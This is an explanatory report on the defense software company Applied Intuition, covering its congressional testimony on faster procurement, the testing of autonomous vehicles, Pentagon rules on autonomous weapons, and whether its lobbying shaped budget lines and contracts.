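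Applied Intuition is taking part in a slower trial of a more ordinary task, moving trainees around a base, for which the Army still wants far more than ten days of evidence. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) lists the company among five entrants in a challenge to replace human drivers on military bases, with up to $30 million in prizes. At Fort Benning in Georgia, people will drive the vehicles for the first few weeks to map the approved routes. The vehicles will then go through phased demonstrations and evaluations.

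### The argument over speed

The case for buying faster rests mainly on the war in Ukraine. Jenkins told the committee that, according to contacts there, a new solution lasts about six weeks before the enemy finds a countermeasure. Mark Valentine of Skydio said Russian jamming made the company's first drones in Ukraine perform badly. Engineers rewrote the radio's software in days, tested it for a few more, and had it in field trials a few days after that. A program that needed two years to fund the change would have been useless. Commercial software also spreads its development costs over many customers, while the Pentagon pays the full cost of anything it builds alone.

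Testing is still just as necessary. Suppose a vehicle makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 missions. Soldiers who run 50 missions with it have about a 95% chance of never seeing one. They can judge well whether a vehicle is useful, but they can't reliably find rare failures in two weeks. This is a serious problem for Brown's proposal to release money automatically after success in the field. Frequent updates make it harder still, because a five-week cycle produces about ten versions a year, and any of them may fix one fault and introduce another.

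Ludwig proposes continuous testing, and the Pentagon's own testers largely agree. According to the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), removing human operators from a system creates new challenges that require iterative evaluation. Simulation can help by running each new version through thousands of old situations. But Applied Intuition sells both testing tools and its own autonomy system, so somebody else should decide what counts as a pass. The Pentagon has an operational testing office for this purpose. That office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

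Ludwig's written statement is less convincing on how to measure success. He proposed judging defense programs by how quickly they bring capability "onto contract". A signed contract gives the supplier what it needs, but the working equipment that soldiers need can arrive years later, as Saildrone's experience suggests.

Members of both parties worry about depending on one supplier. Smith said that the government gave Lockheed Martin so much control over the F-35 fighter at the start that "they owned us". Licensing software could repeat the mistake, since the Pentagon would have no code to fall back on if a vendor raised its prices or went out of business. Ludwig proposed licensing from several vendors and making companies compete for software separately from hardware. Sankar suggested judging a dependence by how long it takes to undo, since two days would be harmless but two decades would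 not. These are good answers if the Pentagon keeps paying rival vendors and enforces common standards, which costs money and slows the process somewhat.

Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, raised the question of oversight, asking how far companies should be able to sell the military a "black box" that it cannot repair or inspect. In response, Sankar discussed only switching costs. Ludwig's written statement proposes that the Pentagon own its data but does not mention a right to examine a vendor's code.

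The reforms would also benefit the companies that asked for them. Representative Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, called the existing system rigged and said defense contractors had spent $2.5 billion on lobbying and $285 million on campaign contributions over two decades. He was attacking the five largest contractors on behalf of firms like those at the hearing, but Applied Intuition has also hired former congressional staff as lobbyists and set up a PAC, on a far smaller scale. Its financial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, especially as Smith and Rogers had reached similar conclusions without such an interest. But the hearing included no testimony from auditors, weapons testers or serving officers, who would have been the most likely to explain the purpose of the slow steps.

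### Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) gives the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target meets this definition, but one that flies itself to a target chosen by a person does not.

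The directive does not ban such weapons, as a War on the Rocks article on myths about the policy pointed out. It also does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. Any proposal within the department to develop an autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

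The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That can mean judgment about where and when to release a weapon, not necessarily about each target. The directive also requires rigorous hardware and software checks, realistic testing, and suitable training and doctrine. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted that these measures once had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as intended and now have to "provide sufficient confidence", and called this a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how software will behave in a war, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

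The directive covers autonomous systems only if they are weapons, so it would not apply to an unarmed squad vehicle carrying supplies. It would apply if the Army mounted a gun on the same vehicle and let software choose the targets, even if the driving software had not changed.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may soon change, though the 2023 version still appears to be in force as of December 2026. Weaver (2026) reported in June, in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, that the president was directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said an update of the directive was pending after a White House memorandum, which was probably the same order. The article argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse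 semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

Some critics want Congress to set its own limits. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026) urged lawmakers to put "robust guardrails" in the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. The Pentagon can rewrite a directive alone, whereas limits in the NDAA would bind it until Congress changed the law. But Congress would be slow to correct a limit that turned out badly, the sort of rigidity Ludwig complained about in procurement.

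### What the company has said about lethal force

Younis has come closest to stating a principle. According to TBPN Digest's *Qasar Younis on Applied Intuition's path to becoming the software backbone* (2025), a summary of an interview, he argued for teams of humans and machines over full autonomy, especially in defense, because stopping the vehicle cannot undo a lethal error. In civilian driving, a car whose software can't handle a situation can often pull over. But "teaming" could mean that a person approves every strike, or that one person supervises a hundred drones that choose their own targets.

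Jacobs had raised a similar concern at the 2024 hearing, saying that an AI used for strikes needs something like 100% accuracy, unlike many commercial products. The reply, which the transcript attributes to Sankar, was that self-driving cars face many of the same challenges because hitting a pedestrian is unacceptable. The comparison works for detecting people but not for deciding what to do about them, because a car should avoid everyone it detects, while a weapon has to distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering.

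Ludwig has mostly discussed what the technology can do. His written statement lists "Automatic or Aided Target Recognition" among the technologies that could help American forces, and calls for autonomous systems that the military, Congress and the public can trust. When members asked about removing pilots from old fighters, he said that the human body was now the most fragile part of an aircraft and that advanced AI could make new abilities possible. Neither remark shows how much human control over force he would require, because recognizing a target does not include deciding to attack it, and his comment about pilots concerned flying.

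Brown was blunter about the purpose, writing that technology companies will "rapidly deliver AI into weapons" when the country next mobilizes. The essay leaves it to soldiers to judge what works but doesn't discuss human judgment over the use of force.

None of the three appears to have taken a public position on Directive 3000.09, its pending update or the proposed guardrails in the NDAA. The company's products aren't evidence of one either, because a firm can sell software for fighter jets and drone swarms under the present rules whether it wants them loosened, tightened or unchanged.

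## Is there evidence that the advocacy changed policy or spending?

The best evidence of influence would be a document that connects a request to a result, such as a law that repeats distinctive wording from a company's draft or a statement by a bill's sponsor that the company suggested a provision. A budget line would also be evidence if it matched a request the company had disclosed beforehand, especially if the administration had not asked for the money. Without such evidence, one has to argue that nothing else explains the outcome, which is hard when so many people want the same thing.

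A contract that follows lobbying is, by itself, weak evidence that the lobbying worked. Companies tend to lobby for programs in which they already have a stake, so the prospect of the contract may have prompted the lobbying. Congress may also have planned to provide the money anyway. If ten suppliers asked for more autonomy funding that Congress was already going to approve because of alarm over the war in Ukraine, all ten could claim credit without having affected the decision.

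Vague disclosures make it even easier to match lobbying to a spending increase. Sherman (2025) reported in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* that the administration wanted $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Holland & Knight disclosed lobbying in early 2025 on autonomous systems at the CDAO, the Air Force and the Navy. That description would fit increases in a great many of the 348 budget lines.

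### A $15 million increase for the CDAO's platform

The CDAO's share of the money is the easiest to trace. Much of it is in a budget line called Alpha-1, which pays for data labeling, testing tools, simulation and other shared resources for military AI, according to HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*. The line received $53.3 million in fiscal year 2025. In June 2025, the administration requested $582.6 million for 2026, nearly eleven times as much. About $441.8 million of that was in the ordinary budget request. The administration probably expected the rest to come from a separate budget bill, which Congress passed in July.

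The spending act became law on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). Congress's explanatory statement, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, breaks down the changes to Alpha-1:

| Alpha-1 in fiscal year 2026 | $ million (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary budget request | 441.8 |
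| Added for "AI-ready data" | +5.7 |
| Added for "autonomy enterprise platform" | +15.0 |
| Removed for "insufficient information" | −61.0 |
| Final amount | 401.6 |

The $15 million is the closest known match between the company's disclosed lobbying and a decision by Congress. Applied Intuition described its January 2025 production contract as support for the CDAO's "Autonomy Enterprise Platform". A year later, Congress added money for a platform of the same name, beyond what the administration had requested. The money is hard to divert because the Pentagon must treat such additions as "congressional special interest items" and carry them in its accounts at the stated amount.

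The company had a strong reason to want a bigger CDAO budget. Its contract was worth up to $171.1 million over three years, or about $57 million a year if the CDAO used all of it. That is more than the Alpha-1 line received in 2025. Other offices could have paid for some of the work, but the company would probably have struggled to reach the contract's ceiling without a budget increase.

Even so, the match doesn't prove that the advocacy led to the increase. The explanatory statement names neither a sponsor nor a supplier for the $15 million. Members of Congress can request such increases in letters that they generally don't have to publish, and the CDAO's own staff could have asked them for the money. Small additions are also routine. The same tables include $1.2 million for a "ruggedized snowmobile" and $1.5 million to make helicopter ammunition lighter.

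The Alpha-1 line as a whole ended up $40 million below the ordinary request, so Holland & Knight's lobbyists failed if they wanted full funding for it. They may have succeeded if they wanted more money for the platform, but that gain was less than 4% of the line.

### Autonomy Factory and how the CDAO chose its supplier

On 14 May 2026, Applied Intuition announced that the CDAO had selected it to build the platform for Autonomy Factory, a program to speed up the integration, testing and fielding of autonomous systems. Military offices would share one set of tools instead of building their own simulations and collecting their own data. The company said the CDAO had combined these functions "with Congressional support".

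Autonomy Factory sounds much like the platform in the 2025 contract, and the $15 million may well have helped pay for it. But the company called the program new and did not mention the earlier contract or the spending act. It also did not disclose the contract's value, the selection method or any rival bidders. The work could fall under the existing $171.1 million ceiling or be a separate award.

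The 2025 production contract followed a successful prototype for the DIU. The DIU usually makes prototype awards through "other transactions", which allow a production contract without new bidding if the original award was competitive. The company did not identify the prototype, but it may have been its work on the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, for which the Army and the DIU selected it in November 2022. According to Applied Intuition (2022), that competitive prototyping phase had a $49 million ceiling and was to last 24 months, so it would have ended shortly before the production award.

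Congress allowed a similar route in 2026. Under the explanatory statement, added funds must go to competitive awards or to programs that have won such awards before. The CDAO could therefore have spent the $15 million with its existing supplier if the earlier award was competitive.

Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's chief, appeared before a House Armed Services subcommittee on the day of the Autonomy Factory announcement. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) reported that the office had cut the time for awarding other transactions from years to as little as 45 days. He described many of the office's projects but did not mention Autonomy Factory or Applied Intuition.

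### Other explanations for the money and the award

The company may have been chosen on its merits. It had completed the DIU prototype and already had a place on the Pentagon's blanket purchase agreement for testing, which Applied Intuition (2024) said had a ceiling of $249 million shared among several suppliers. It won that place around the time its first outside lobbyists registered, so it had probably bid before they could do much to help. Lobbying is therefore unlikely to explain how it first became a credible supplier.

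A credible vendor is not necessarily the best one, though, and a contest like the one the Air Force is running for its drone wingmen would be better evidence of merit. *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA Production Contracts* (Smith, 2026) reported that six vendors had won contracts for the autonomy software and that the Air Force planned to pick a primary provider by summer 2027. There is no public record of a comparable contest for Autonomy Factory.

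The Pentagon also had its own reasons for wanting this kind of software. Defense Daily's *CDAO Supporting DoD Autonomy Efforts With Autonomy Scaffolding* described autonomy as one of three lines of effort in the Alpha-1 portfolio when Replicator, a program begun in 2023 to field thousands of low-cost drones, was still new. The administration's interest has kept growing, and for fiscal year 2027 it requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Lobbying by one software company is a poor explanation for a request that large. Holland & Knight also reported contacting only Congress in early 2025, so its disclosed work that quarter does not account for what the administration requested.

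These priorities explain the growth of Alpha-1 and the CDAO's need for a supplier, but they don't explain the $15 million increase as well, because the administration had not requested it. Applied Intuition's lobbying is a plausible cause, but other companies, including developers who expected to use the platform, may also have asked for it.

The company's Navy contracts are weaker evidence. In March 2026, Applied Intuition (2026) announced that it had delivered the Data Edge Collection Kit, which gathers data for developing military AI. The spending act had become law only six weeks earlier, so the work almost certainly began with earlier money. The $25 million award in October was for software that combines camera and infrared feeds on five destroyers to detect and track other vessels. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) reports that in the same week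 the Navy quadrupled the ceiling of an inspection contract with another company, Gecko, to $300 million. The Navy was evidently buying new technology from more than one firm, and no public evidence connects either of Applied Intuition's awards to a particular lobbying request.

### Which procurement reforms did the company get?

The government has adopted much of what Ludwig asked for in 2024. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for developing software, with other transaction agreements as a default way to award contracts under it. An executive order in April gave commercial products first preference. Stanley later told Congress that the Defense Department should use commercial innovation rather than compete with it, which is close to Ludwig's "buy before build".

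Congress also supported the DIU, as Ludwig had requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's tables list $429.5 million for the unit across three budget lines in fiscal year 2026, about nine times the ordinary budget request. The unit was due to receive about $1 billion more from the separate budget law.

Congress renewed the small-business research programs too. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (Michael, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief called them an "indispensable lifeline" for small businesses. Ludwig had also wanted extra money for the follow-on contracts that turn research into products. The spending act added $3 million to train contracting officers to handle these contracts. The training may make the contracts easier to win, but the $3 million does not fund them.

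Other people at the 2024 hearing benefited from the same reforms. The Pentagon already had a program, APFIT, much like the bridge fund Jenkins of Saildrone wanted. It pays to get new technologies into production and use. According to Michael, APFIT is now permanent in law, received $1 billion from the 2025 budget law, and delivered more than $800 million across 32 projects in a year. The spending act added another $75 million.

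Brown's proposal to release more money automatically when a prototype succeeds has been less successful. The Senate Appropriations Committee's published guidance still requires the Pentagon to get approval before moving more than $15 million or 20% of a research budget line, whichever is less, into or out of that line. A program office with a successful prototype may therefore need to return to Congress for approval to fund the next stage.

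Appropriators supported faster buying but warned that speed had to be weighed against cost and performance. They also worried that recent cuts to the acquisition workforce would slow the reforms. They endorsed digital engineering as a way to improve weapons testing, a position that suits Applied Intuition as a seller of simulation software, but insisted that it would not replace live tests. They objected to the Pentagon's 75% cut to the staff of its independent operational testing office and demanded a report on the effects.

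The House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark* for the fiscal year 2026 NDAA put "Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery" in the bill's title. The company shared that aim, but so did Rogers, the committee's chairman, even before Ludwig testified. Defense One (2025) reported that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, was among those warning that programs would stay late and over budget unless the Pentagon changed how it builds and buys. Support from an auditor with no commercial interest in the change makes the company's influence harder to isolate.

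Wording shared by a company draft and the enacted law would be better evidence. Rogers invited the company to send statutory language, but if it did, it does not appear to have published any. Without a draft, outsiders cannot compare its wording with the enacted NDAA, Public Law 119-60 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Credit and criticism

No legislator or official appears to have publicly credited Applied Intuition with changing a law, rule or budget line. Driscoll and Wittman praised the company but did not say it had changed policy. On Chinese cars, Ludwig may have strengthened the case for what became the Connected Vehicle Security Act, but Moolenaar suggested such a law at the hearing, and there is no sign that the idea came from the company.

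When Applied Intuition announced the CDAO contract in 2025, Jason Brown said in its release that the company was grateful for "DOD and Congressional recognition" of the importance of software sustainment. This suggests that Congress had done something the company valued, but not that the company had persuaded Congress to do it.

In his testimony, Michael gave more specific credit to the House Select Committee on China, thanking it for information behind much of the department's effort to protect the research it funds from foreign influence. Ludwig had testified to the same committee five months earlier, but about vehicles rather than research security.

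There also appears to be no published investigation of the company's lobbying, and no criticism specifically of its influence. This is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find, since a company with a modest lobbying budget attracts few reporters. Congress is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the company's letters and drafts to members can stay private unless someone releases them.
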